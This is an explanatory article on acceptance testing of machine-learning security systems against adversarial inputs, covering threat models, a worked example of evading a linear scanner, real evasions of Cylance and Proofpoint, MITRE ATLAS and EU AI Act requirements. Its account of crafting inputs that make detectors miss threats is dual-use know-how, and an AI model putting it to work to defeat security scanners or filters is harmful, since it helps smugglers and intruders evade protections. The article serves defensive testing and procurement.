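# Acceptance testing of machine-learning systems against adversarial inputs, and training operators for attacks

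## What it means to accept a system that someone may attack

Acceptance testing is the stage at which a buyer checks a delivered system against its specification and decides whether to take it into service. This is harder when the system contains a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour is learned from examples instead of set by written rules, and when someone stands to gain from making that model fail. A smuggler wants a baggage scanner to pass a bag it should stop. An intruder wants the software that monitors a power company's network to classify hostile traffic as routine. Before the system goes live, a buyer who expects such attacks can test it with inputs built to make it fail and train its operators to notice and respond to attacks.

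### Acceptance as equipment buyers know it

IEEE's *Acceptance Testing*, a reference entry from the engineers' professional association, describes acceptance testing from the customer's point of view, as a check that the delivered system does its job in the conditions it will meet. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has made this check a standard procedure for plants that treat water or make chemicals, in *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024). The equipment tested is operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes.

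The procedure has two main tests. In the factory acceptance test, usually held at the vendor's premises, the parties check that the system matches its specification. In the site acceptance test, they check the installation at the plant against the applicable standards, specifications and instructions. Testers follow a plan drawn from checklists. They test the alarms, switch over redundant units, and confirm that signals reach the operator's display. They record every problem on a "punch list" with its remedy, the party responsible and the completion date. According to IEC, the paperwork is needed because owners, buyers and vendors otherwise spend a long time arguing over who has to do what.

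The procedure tests whether the system does what its specification says it should do. The standard hardly covers deliberate attack beyond a few network checks, and it refers readers to a separate series, IEC 62443, for cyber security.

Airport screening is a closer comparison, because the buyer already expects an adversary. *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) buys its scanners. A detection standard sets the prohibited items a machine must find, the minimum detection rate, and the maximum false alarm rate. A government laboratory tests the machine under controlled conditions, and TSA may then try it at selected airports. For the standards the auditors reviewed, getting from standard to working equipment took two to seven years. One party can run a test and another judge the results.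 The trade outlet HSToday describes an arrangement for donated equipment in which a TSA-approved contractor carries out the site acceptance test and TSA officials decide from the data whether the system has passed.

A system that passes acceptance testing can also fall below the required standard later. In 2015 and 2016 the Department of Homeland Security removed a sample of explosives detectors and bottled-liquid scanners from airports and found that some no longer met the requirements on which TSA had certified them. TSA officials blamed poor maintenance. Routine calibration had not revealed the decline because it shows only that a unit is minimally working. According to GAO, TSA began in 2020 to require reviews after deployment.

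### What changes when the component is learned

A detection rate is an average over the items in the test, so it predicts performance in service only as far as the items in service resemble those in the test. This problem is manageable for explosives because a laboratory can work from a list of likely materials. In 2016 TSA drew up a ranked list of more than 300 explosive materials that an attacker would most likely use.

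Nobody can draw up the matching list for a learned model. Its engineers chose the training data and the architecture (the layout of the calculations), but they did not write the rule the model learned, so a tester has no line of code to check against the specification. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately. If a model errs on one input in ten thousand, the buyer's test report will show 99.99 per cent accuracy, but an attacker who finds one of the exceptions can send it repeatedly.

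*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, so buyers have to rely on testing. Engineers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack can undo them.

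The basic terms come from the same taxonomy. In an *evasion attack*, the attacker alters an input to make a trained model give a wrong answer, often one the attacker chose. The altered input is an *adversarial input*, which researchers usually call an adversarial example. In *data poisoning*, the attacker adds or changes examples in the training data. A *backdoor* is a pattern that the attacker ties to a wrong answer during training and later adds to an input to trigger that answer. *Model theft*, which NIST calls model extraction, means learning the details of a model by sending it queries.

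An acceptance test with adversarial inputs mostly measures the first of these. It could reveal a backdoor, but only by luck if the tester does not know the trigger. Poisoning and theft require other checks, on where the supplier got its data and who may query the model.

Before testing for evasion, the buyer needs a *threat model*, a statement of who attacks, what they want, what they know and what they can change. Tests differ in how much the attacker is assumed to know. In a *white-box* test the tester can see inside the model, including its architecture and weights. In a *black-box* test the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box tests fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and white-box assumptions very strong; testers make those assumptions mainly to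 learn how the system performs against the worst opponent. White-box testing also lets the tester build an *adaptive attack*, one designed to beat the particular defence in place, but it requires access that the vendor of a closed product may not want to give.

Attackers can target a product even when they can't see the model inside it. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can evade a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also build a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and use that attack on the real one.

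The test must also limit what the attacker can change, because anyone can defeat an image classifier by replacing the whole image. Researchers usually write this limit as ε (epsilon). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, apply it to each number in the input, so every element of the change, η, must lie between −ε and +ε. For a picture with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 lets the attacker brighten or darken each pixel by up to a tenth of the full range. An ordinary 8-bit image file cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of that range, so changes below that size should not affect a classifier's output.

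Once ε is fixed, a tester can report *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model still handles correctly when each is attacked within that limit. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wants. The two need not add up to 100 per cent, because a tester may count only attempts on inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack. To make a useful *robustness claim*, a vendor therefore has to specify the system, the behaviour it maintains, the attacks, and the standard it meets, because "95 per cent robust" means almost nothing without these details.

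### Why ordinary testing misses the attack

A small calculation shows how a model can look perfectly stable and still be easy to defeat. Imagine a scanner that takes 1,000 measurements of a bag, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is above zero:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

Every weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. A bag with a bomb scores 0.5, so the alarm correctly sounds. Each measurement may change by at most 0.1.

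An ordinary tester checks stability by adding random noise. Each of the 1,000 measurements goes up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, which changes the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Most of these changes cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is 0.001 × √1000, or about 0.03. To stop the alarm, the noise would have to move the score by 0.5, or about sixteen standard deviations, which has a probability below one in 10⁵⁴. The tester could run noisy copies of the bag for years and would still report that the scanner is stable.

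An attacker who knows the weights lowers every measurement that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every measurement that has a negative weight by 0.1, rather than choosing the directions by coin toss. Every change then lowers the score, and because the sizes of the weights add up to 10, the score falls by 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the alarm stays silent. No single change was larger than the tester's, and changes of slightly more than 0.05 would have been enough.

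Testing longer does not help, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to move 1,000 measurements up or down, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, and only a vanishingly small fraction of them are harmful. Hiding the weights does not help much either if the scanner displays its score. The attacker can nudge one measurement at a time, see whether the score rises or falls, and learn the sign of every weight after 1,000 trials.

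Goodfellow and colleagues show that if a model has n inputs and weights of average size m, a chosen change of ε to each input moves the score by εmn, which grows in proportion to n. The typical effect of a random change grows only with the square root of n. In the scanner, the chosen change moves the score about 32 times as far as a typical random one. With a million inputs of the same kind, it would move the score 1,000 times as far.

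In one experiment, a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on ordinary digits. When each pixel was allowed to move by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate was 99 per cent, although people can read such images without difficulty.

Neural networks also withstand random changes to their inputs better than deliberately chosen ones. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a network still classified 51 per cent correctly. Chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Two of their small networks made no errors on the training digits under moderate noise, but chosen changes little more than half that size reduced the accuracy of one of them to zero.

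Training a model on noisy data gives very little protection against attack, though a vendor may answer that it has already done so. In a control experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with two kinds of random noise added, then attacked them. The networks got 86.2 and 90.4 per cent of the attacked digits wrong, compared with 89.4 per cent for a network trained without the noise.

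It is less certain how far the scanner example explains neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks fail because they behave almost like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise and found evidence against it: an input and its adversarial version did not lie in the same linear region of the network, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Theorists are still working on the question. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, addresses the family of networks common in image recognition. A buyer can leave the cause to them, since the failure itself is easy to reproduce.

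Evasion is also older than the current generation of models. Vassilev and colleagues trace its early forms to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two 2004 papers that demonstrated it against linear spam filters. In 2013 Szegedy's group and a group around Battista Biggio independently found an efficient way to compute the harmful changes to inputs, and Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples". Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, later connected the deep-learning work to the earlier research on simpler models, partly because they thought misconceptions about evaluating security had become common.

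### Testing the system and training its operators

A tester can only try attacks that somebody has thought of. Open-ended *red teaming*, in which people play the attacker without a fixed list of cases, can cover more attacks, but it too ends when the system goes into service. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), states that complete security against adversaries will never be possible because their techniques keep evolving. It therefore asks designers to work out how they would notice a sudden rise in the model's error rate, and warns that they cannot rely on the model itself to reveal it.

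Other instruments can detect some attacks, but much of that work falls to the *operator*, the control-room engineer, border officer or analyst who uses or supervises the system. Training can teach operators to recognise *attack signatures*, observable signs in an input or in the system's behaviour that an attack may be under way. Operators can also rehearse the *fallback*, the manual or non-AI mode they return to when the system can't be trusted. NCSC wants everyone involved, from those who set the requirements to those who use the system, to understand the threats, although most of its training advice concerns developers.

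People can find attacks that a test suite leaves out. NIST's taxonomy describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that sent the pages it was unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing fine perturbations, so a test suite made up only of small changes within some ε would have included no attacks of this kind.

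The same case also shows a weakness in relying on operators, because analysts saw those pages only when the model was unsure. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one of their networks, it got 89.4 per cent of the digits wrong with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A system that refers only doubtful cases to people would have referred few of those. Small perturbations may also be invisible, so that an operator who does look at the input finds nothing wrong with it. A buyer who relied on operators alone would not know how often an attack could get past them. An acceptance test with adversarial inputs can measure this, at least for the attacks in the test.

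## Deciding which attacks are worth testing for

A buyer can pay for only a small fraction of the attacks a tester could run. The threat model guides the choice among them, and it is useful only if it is specific enough to rule some out.

### Writing the threat model

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the US research organisation RAND about hiding targets from military AI, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues reduce a threat assessment to four questions. Does the opponent want to interfere with this system? What could they plausibly do to its outputs? What resources would they need? What could the defender do about it, and what resources would that take? To answer these, a buyer has to establish several things about the attacker.

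Deciding which attacks to test for starts with the attacker's goal. A smuggler needs one particular wrong answer, "no threat", while a vandal may be satisfied with any mistake. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call the first attack targeted and the second untargeted. They also suggest checking whether the attacker has an easier way to get what they want without causing a wrong label. If so, a test that counts wrong labels may miss the real problem.

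The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are too vague to define an attacker's knowledge in a contract. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) quotes one paper whose white-box attacker has the training data and another whose white-box attacker does not. It is safer to state separately whether the attacker has access to the architecture, the weights, the training data, and whatever the product shows its users.

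Keeping these secret may help less than a vendor hopes. Zhang and colleagues at RAND trained a small network to 73 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and then attacked it. An attacker with full knowledge of the system cut its accuracy to 8 per cent, and one who had to assemble their own data and guessed the architecture wrong still cut it to 18 per cent. But *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) cites research in realistic settings where attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for attackers with full knowledge. The RAND team warns that its numbers will vary from case to case and recommends measuring them on the production model.

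The buyer also has to state where the attacker can touch the input and what they may change. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five situations:

- The attacker receives an input and may make only changes that nobody can see.
- The attacker may change the input visibly but must preserve its content, like a pirate who crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter.
- Any input will do if it looks innocent to a person, such as a disguise that gets a banned visitor past both a face-recognition camera and the guards.
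- Any input will do if it carries a payload, such as an advertisement in a spam message or working code in malware.
- Any input will do at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone in private.

An attacker's budget includes skill and time as well as money. Researchers usually measure it by counting queries, but this can mislead. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on machine-learning attacks.

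The number of attempts can matter more than the success rate of each one. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working and failures have no consequences, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition can also favour the defender. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a vehicle's camouflage fools a drone's software on 99 per cent of video frames, the software will still spot the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. A threat model should therefore record how many attempts the attacker gets and whether a failed one alerts anyone.

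The last factor is the cost of a wrong output. Misses and false alarms need separate cost estimates, as do accidental errors and attacks. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake. An ordinary borrower may repay the money, or a court may make them, but a fraudster will have moved it to a country that does not cooperate.

### Listing candidate attacks with MITRE ATLAS

Once the buyer has described the attacker, the testers need a list of things that attacker might do. They often start with ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATLAS complements ATT&CK, MITRE's broader catalogue of hacking methods. ATLAS is organised mainly into tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 edition had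 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. MITRE (2026) reports that one project contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, as part of work to cover language models and agents.

Not all of these techniques are worth testing for. A tester can go through the tactics in order and check whether the attacker in the threat model has the knowledge and access each technique requires. If a technique needs thousands of queries and the system accepts none from outsiders, the tester can rule it out, unless the attacker could buy the same product and practise on that. Each remaining technique becomes a test case with a starting input, a limit on what may change and a definition of success. The mitigations help the tester judge whether the buyer could block the attack more cheaply than they could test for it.

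ATLAS can also help rank attacks, because since September 2025 its data file has given each technique a maturity label based on the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means only that the technique has worked in research or an academic setting, which is a reason to rank it lower, although a government that expects to face a capable state may still want to test for it.

*MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a note by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends the catalogue because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. But using the catalogue can become a checkbox exercise too. Its maturity labels describe techniques in general, not the product being tested, and it does not include attacks that nobody has reported to MITRE.

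### The case for testing

Security systems have opponents who want to defeat them and often have plenty of time to try. Even Raff and colleagues, who are sceptical of most spending in this area, accept this for governments, whose adversaries can pursue many routes at once, and for banks, which criminals attack continuously. They expect the problem to grow because, as a company improves its ordinary security, fooling the model eventually becomes the easiest way in.

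Selling a product widely gives attackers the chance to study it. Researchers took apart the anti-virus product Cylance and found a list it used to avoid false alarms. When they added text from that list to malicious files, the product classified the files as harmless. Home users could buy the software, so anyone could have done the same. Raff and colleagues conclude that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies. A buyer who tested for this attack before signing the contract would have found the weakness ahead of attackers.

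Wrong outputs can also kill people. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds its software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Nobody was attacking the car, but an attacker who could cause the same confusion could cause the same kind of crash. The car had a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), so Zhang and colleagues use the crash as a warning that several sensors can fail together.

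Attacks also improve faster than governments buy equipment. Zhang and colleagues began with an audio attack that needed full knowledge of the model and did not work reliably when played through the air. Before they finished, other researchers published FAKEBOB, an attack that needs only to query the model and succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of over-the-air tests. Those tests mostly took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker beside the microphone. Still, airport scanners take so long to get from standard to working equipment that a buyer should hesitate to rule out an attack just because it is impractical today.

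### The case against testing broadly

The sceptics mostly object to spending money on the wrong attacks.

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules: the attacker receives a random input and may change it by no more than a small ε. They looked for a real product whose attacker would have to keep the change invisible, but found no compelling example. They also note that ε is a poor measure of visibility, since shifting a picture by one pixel hardly shows but changes the pixel values a great deal. In their best-known example, an attacker wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign. Knocking the sign over works every time, whereas adding a subtle pattern takes expertise and may not work on that car's model.

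This is a good argument against relying on a small-ε test, but a much weaker one against testing at all, because the same paper describes many real attackers, including spammers, malware writers and video pirates. Small-ε tests are also still somewhat useful as a screen. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails under small changes is vulnerable to that attacker too, but passing shows little about how the model handles large changes.

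Zhang and colleagues tested how well attacks work outside the computer. They printed patterned patches designed to hide a vehicle, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. They assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the software. In digital tests, the patches had cut detection to nearly zero. In the field, they interfered with detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that hiding something from a distant military sensor might take a patch the size of a football field.

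In an audio experiment, simple distortions reduced a speaker-recognition system's accuracy more than a sophisticated adversarial attack did. The system identified 82 per cent of unaltered voice clips correctly. Accuracy fell to 70 per cent under the attack, 56 per cent with added static, and 32 per cent with a lower sampling rate. The attack was built to fool transcription software, so the comparison is a little unfair. In a radar experiment, placing reflectors on vehicles lowered a combined score for finding and naming the vehicles from 57 to 32 per cent, but retraining the model raised it to 56 per cent.

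The Jeep result depends on who controls the viewpoint. The Jeep's driver could not choose the drone's height or angle, but a burglar knows the height and angle of a wall-mounted camera and stands a few metres from it. The study also left out decoys that trigger false alarms and attacks delivered through a hacked network, and in its scenario people reviewed every positive detection.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue most directly that attackers prefer simple methods. They ran the phishing-detector study that NIST's taxonomy cites, in which attackers relied on simple image edits. Most of the pages the detector had difficulty classifying were just unlike its training data. They also describe Facebook's spam defence, which has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The early layers block attackers who send many queries, few events reach the deep-learning layer, and the result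 is not returned immediately. An attacker may not know that a model rejected them. Testing only the deep-learning model would therefore miss most of the defences an attacker has to get past.

Academic research has provided little information about costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the human effort.

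Raff and colleagues put costs at the centre. They compare an ordinary model with a robust one, which resists attacks but makes more ordinary mistakes. Suppose the ordinary model is right a fraction A of the time, a fraction p of inputs are attacks, and the robust model loses z in accuracy. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. If an attack costs the same as an ordinary error, the two models break even when

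z = p × A

If accuracy is 95 per cent and one input in 100 is an attack, the robust model becomes the worse choice once it loses more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This comparison leaves out training, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation for the robust model.

The answer changes quickly with the assumptions. If an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives

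z = pAr / (1 − p + pr)

When r is 10, the robust model can lose 8.7 points and still break even. But this assumes that every attack on the ordinary model works. If only a tenth of them work, the break-even loss falls to less than half a point. Adversarial testing measures this success rate, so the cost model supports doing at least some testing before anyone decides whether to adopt a robust model.

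One weakness of the model is that it treats p as fixed, although attackers choose how often to attack and will attack more often once they learn that a method works. The paper's table of risks, which rates poisoning as unrealistic and evasion with little or partial knowledge as realistic, is based partly on judgement.

Their advice to leave robust models for later is for the average company. They exclude high-value targets, government bodies and their suppliers, and firms that supply models to others. They advise these groups to assess risk first, then harden the models most at risk and change the surrounding process. Many buyers of security and critical-infrastructure systems belong to one of these groups.

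### Breaking in instead of fooling the model

An attacker who can break into the network may not need to fool the model, because they can replace its output, alter its data or switch it off. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the Air Force, ranks cyber access to the AI component as the most likely risk and calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection. Conventional threats such as software flaws, insiders and stolen privileges often outweigh the new AI-specific ones.

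For a buyer on a tight budget, this means paying for an ordinary penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in, before paying for elaborate attacks on the model. Limiting who can query the model and see its scores is also cheap, and it removes the feedback many black-box attacks need.

The National Academies warn that camouflage, concealment and deception remain possible even when the network is secure, because an opponent can change the scene in front of the sensor instead of the software. They recommend that red teams look for such attacks and that testers then add what the teams find to formal tests. For backdoors, they suggest using a simulated backdoor to make the model fail and checking that the monitoring system detects the failure.

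### How good is the record of real attacks?

The best-known finding comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, who searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats the point for its own field, but the work it cites for it dates from 2022.

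The paper says that real attackers may compute gradients but that nobody can prove it yet, and it calls for forensic methods to find out. A successful attack looks like an ordinary error unless somebody investigates, and a company that does investigate has little reason to publish what it finds. An attacker can also optimise an input without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes to a file and keep whichever works best.

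Catalogues of attacks need careful reading too. Raff and colleagues examined eight prominent cases, drawn mainly from ATLAS, and most were academic demonstrations or weaknesses that researchers had reported to the vendor. In the one clear case of theft by fooling a model, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face check, then issued invoices under the stolen identities and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues proposed fingerprints or in-person registration as a remedy.

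The evidence that attackers get past working defences is much better for e-mail. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages from five companies over ten months that had passed every layer of security before a recipient reported them. These messages got past whole security systems, but did not necessarily fool a learned model. The sample also leaves out the messages that nobody noticed.

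The public record shows that people defeat deployed systems for money, often with simple tricks, but it is far too patchy to supply the p in Raff's equation. None of the real attacks in these studies involved a perimeter camera or a control room, and a buyer of either should treat that as a gap in the record rather than evidence of safety.

### A spam filter and a perimeter camera

Suppose a power company is buying a spam filter for its office e-mail and a camera that detects people at a substation fence. Both contain a learned model, but they need very different tests.

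| | Spam filter | Perimeter camera |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Spammers and phishers who want a message delivered | A thief or saboteur who wants to enter unseen |
| Access | Can send any message, and may own an account behind the same filter | Can study the camera's position and perhaps buy the same model |
| Tries | Thousands a day, at almost no risk | Few on site, since a failure may bring guards; many in rehearsal |
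| Cheaper non-AI defences | Sender checks, rate limits, a button for reporting bad mail | Fence sensors, better lighting, patrols, a second camera at another angle |
| Cost of one miss | Usually small, but large if an engineer gives away a password | Possible theft, injury or loss of power |
| Adversarial test | A short one, using known tricks | Worth paying for if the alarm depends on the camera |

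For the spam filter, attackers supply new test cases every day and the vendor can keep retraining the model. The buyer can replay recent spam, including messages that got past the old filter, and add some familiar tricks such as text hidden in images. Searching for optimal perturbations would take a lot of work and add little. It does seem worthwhile to check whether the filter leaks information about its model, which a tester can do in an afternoon. Researchers once evaded a filter from the company Proofpoint by reading data that it added to e-mails and using this data to build a copy of the model.

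The camera may run for years before a prepared intruder tries to get past it, so daily use will not reveal the weakness. The company can make a rough estimate of whether testing is worth the cost. Suppose it expects a 10 per cent chance of one such intruder over the camera's life, a 50 per cent chance that the intruder gets past the camera, and $2 million in damage if that happens. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $100,000. If testing the camera and fixing what the test finds would halve that loss, the work reduces the expected loss by $50,000 and is worth doing for $20,000.

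If a fence sensor catches nine out of ten of the intruders the camera misses, the expected loss falls to $10,000 and the same test saves only $5,000. The company would then do better to spend the money on making sure the fence sensor works. All these figures are invented, and the chance of an attack is the least reliable of them. The company can still redo the calculation with an attack five times as likely. The test then saves $25,000 even with the fence sensor, so it is worth buying again.

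If the company does test the camera, it should begin with what an intruder would try first: crawling, hiding behind a sheet of cardboard, or shining a bright light into the lens. If the camera passes, the company can then test printed patterns in a physical trial.

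## From legal and official requirements to a pass mark

Once the power company has chosen which attacks to try on its substation camera, it has to decide what result counts as a pass. Several laws and official guides mention attacks on learned models, and some are binding, but the EU's AI Act and the main guidance for critical infrastructure set no maximum attack success rate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

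The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties for "high-risk" systems on the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market. *Article 15*, which the European Commission publishes online, begins by requiring a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life.

The article places adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as remedies. A separate paragraph covers outsiders who exploit a weakness to change what the system does. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

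Machine-learning researchers use the word "robustness" more broadly than the EU AI Act does. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) compare the legal terms with the research and find shortcomings in the Act's wording. They separate adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns inputs that have drifted from the model's training data. The difference matters to a buyer because a vendor could truthfully say that its camera meets the Act's robustness requirement after testing it only in fog and with a dirty lens, rather than against attacks.

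Article 15 requires providers to state a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use, but it does not require them to state an attack success rate. A buyer may therefore find an accuracy figure in the instructions but nothing about accuracy under attack. The article also requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", without naming cybersecurity.

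According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), providers who break their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 15 does not require the buyer to run an acceptance test.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review lists law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses affected. The rules for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law start on 2 August 2028.

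Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A private power company that buys a system in early 2027 and never changes its design could run it for twenty years without Article 15 applying, so any requirement about adversarial inputs would have to come from the contract.

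Not every model at a power station is high-risk. For some systems, the classification depends on whether they are "safety components", which the amendment narrows to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The term excludes software that only improves efficiency. It would probably cover a model that shuts down an overheating transformer but not one that forecasts electricity demand.

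Providers can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. A product that satisfies the Act's essential requirements counts as satisfying those in Article 15 to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. A buyer who receives such a declaration should check whether it covers adversarial inputs.

Another part of the Act, Article 55, explicitly requires adversarial testing. It has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning highly capable models whose harmful effects could spread across the EU market. These providers must evaluate their models with standardised, up-to-date methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks (*Article 55*, online copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

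A utility buying a control-room assistant built on such a model can ask to see the developer's results. Those results will not be enough to decide whether to accept the assistant, because the developer was looking for dangers to society at large, while the utility is worried about someone who wants one wrong answer from the assistant connected to the utility's equipment.

### Official rules and guidance outside the EU

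The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, covers autonomous weapons. As quoted by the National Academies, it requires the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check whether weapons under that office's oversight have met standards for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". Such a directive binds the department and affects manufacturers through their contracts.

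The weapons must give "sufficient confidence" that the department has minimised the probability and consequences of failure, but the quoted passage gives no number for that confidence. According to the National Academies, a number matters because Air Force testing works from requirements, so it can reveal an attack that pushes a model's performance below the acceptable range. If the requirements don't include a range for performance under attack, a patch of printed cloth can halve the detection rate without the model failing any requirement.

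For power, water and transport, the closest official text is guidance on putting AI into operational technology. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, wrote it with seven partner agencies, including Britain's NCSC and the FBI. The guidance is voluntary and, under a disclaimer at the end, imposes no requirements.

The agencies recommend testing in stages:

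1. Operators start on equipment built for testing, where simple simulations let them repeat tests quickly.
2. They move to more realistic systems that are still outside production, including ones with real control hardware attached.
3. They put the AI into production for further testing only after "sufficient testing" elsewhere.

This order is sensible especially for adversarial tests, because an input that fools a model on a live network might trip a real breaker. The agencies also recommend regular red teaming and adding adversarial inputs to threat models. They do not define "sufficient" or say how many attacks a system should withstand before it moves to the next stage.

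The agencies' worked example gives no figure for how the system should perform when someone feeds it false sensor readings. In the example, an imaginary company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The project should cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, its data traffic must stay below 80 per cent of network bandwidth, and false alarms should be "rare". Elsewhere the agencies recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control and training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors, but each company has to work out its own thresholds.

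The agencies point readers to standards from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), including TS 104 223, which sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. The agencies tell owners to check whether such standards suit their equipment, because AI standards have mostly been developed for office and business computing. A technical specification like TS 104 223 does not bind a buyer or vendor by itself, but they can make it binding by writing it into their contract. Even then, they should also agree on a pass mark for the camera.

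### Why the law has no number

EU lawmakers left the detail to *harmonised standards*, technical documents that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers do not have to use these standards, but a system that meets them is legally presumed to comply.

The standards are late. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the Commission's request in May 2023. The deadline was 30 April 2025, but by the time of the paper the bodies expected to finish in early 2026. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus still cited the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason complying with the Act had proved harder than expected.

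A finished standard may not supply a pass mark either. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the EU had adopted one international standard on robustness, an overview of ways to assess neural networks. It describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no test could show. It sorts assessment methods into statistical tests, mathematical proofs, and methods based on experiment and expert judgement. A planned later part should cover adversarial robustness.

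Tamponi and colleagues argue that "robust" means little until someone specifies which performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. A performance test that counted all mistakes equally would not suit a shop's security cameras or a children's video filter. The shop may accept false alarms if its cameras catch most shoplifters, and the filter should block some harmless videos so that it never shows a harmful one.

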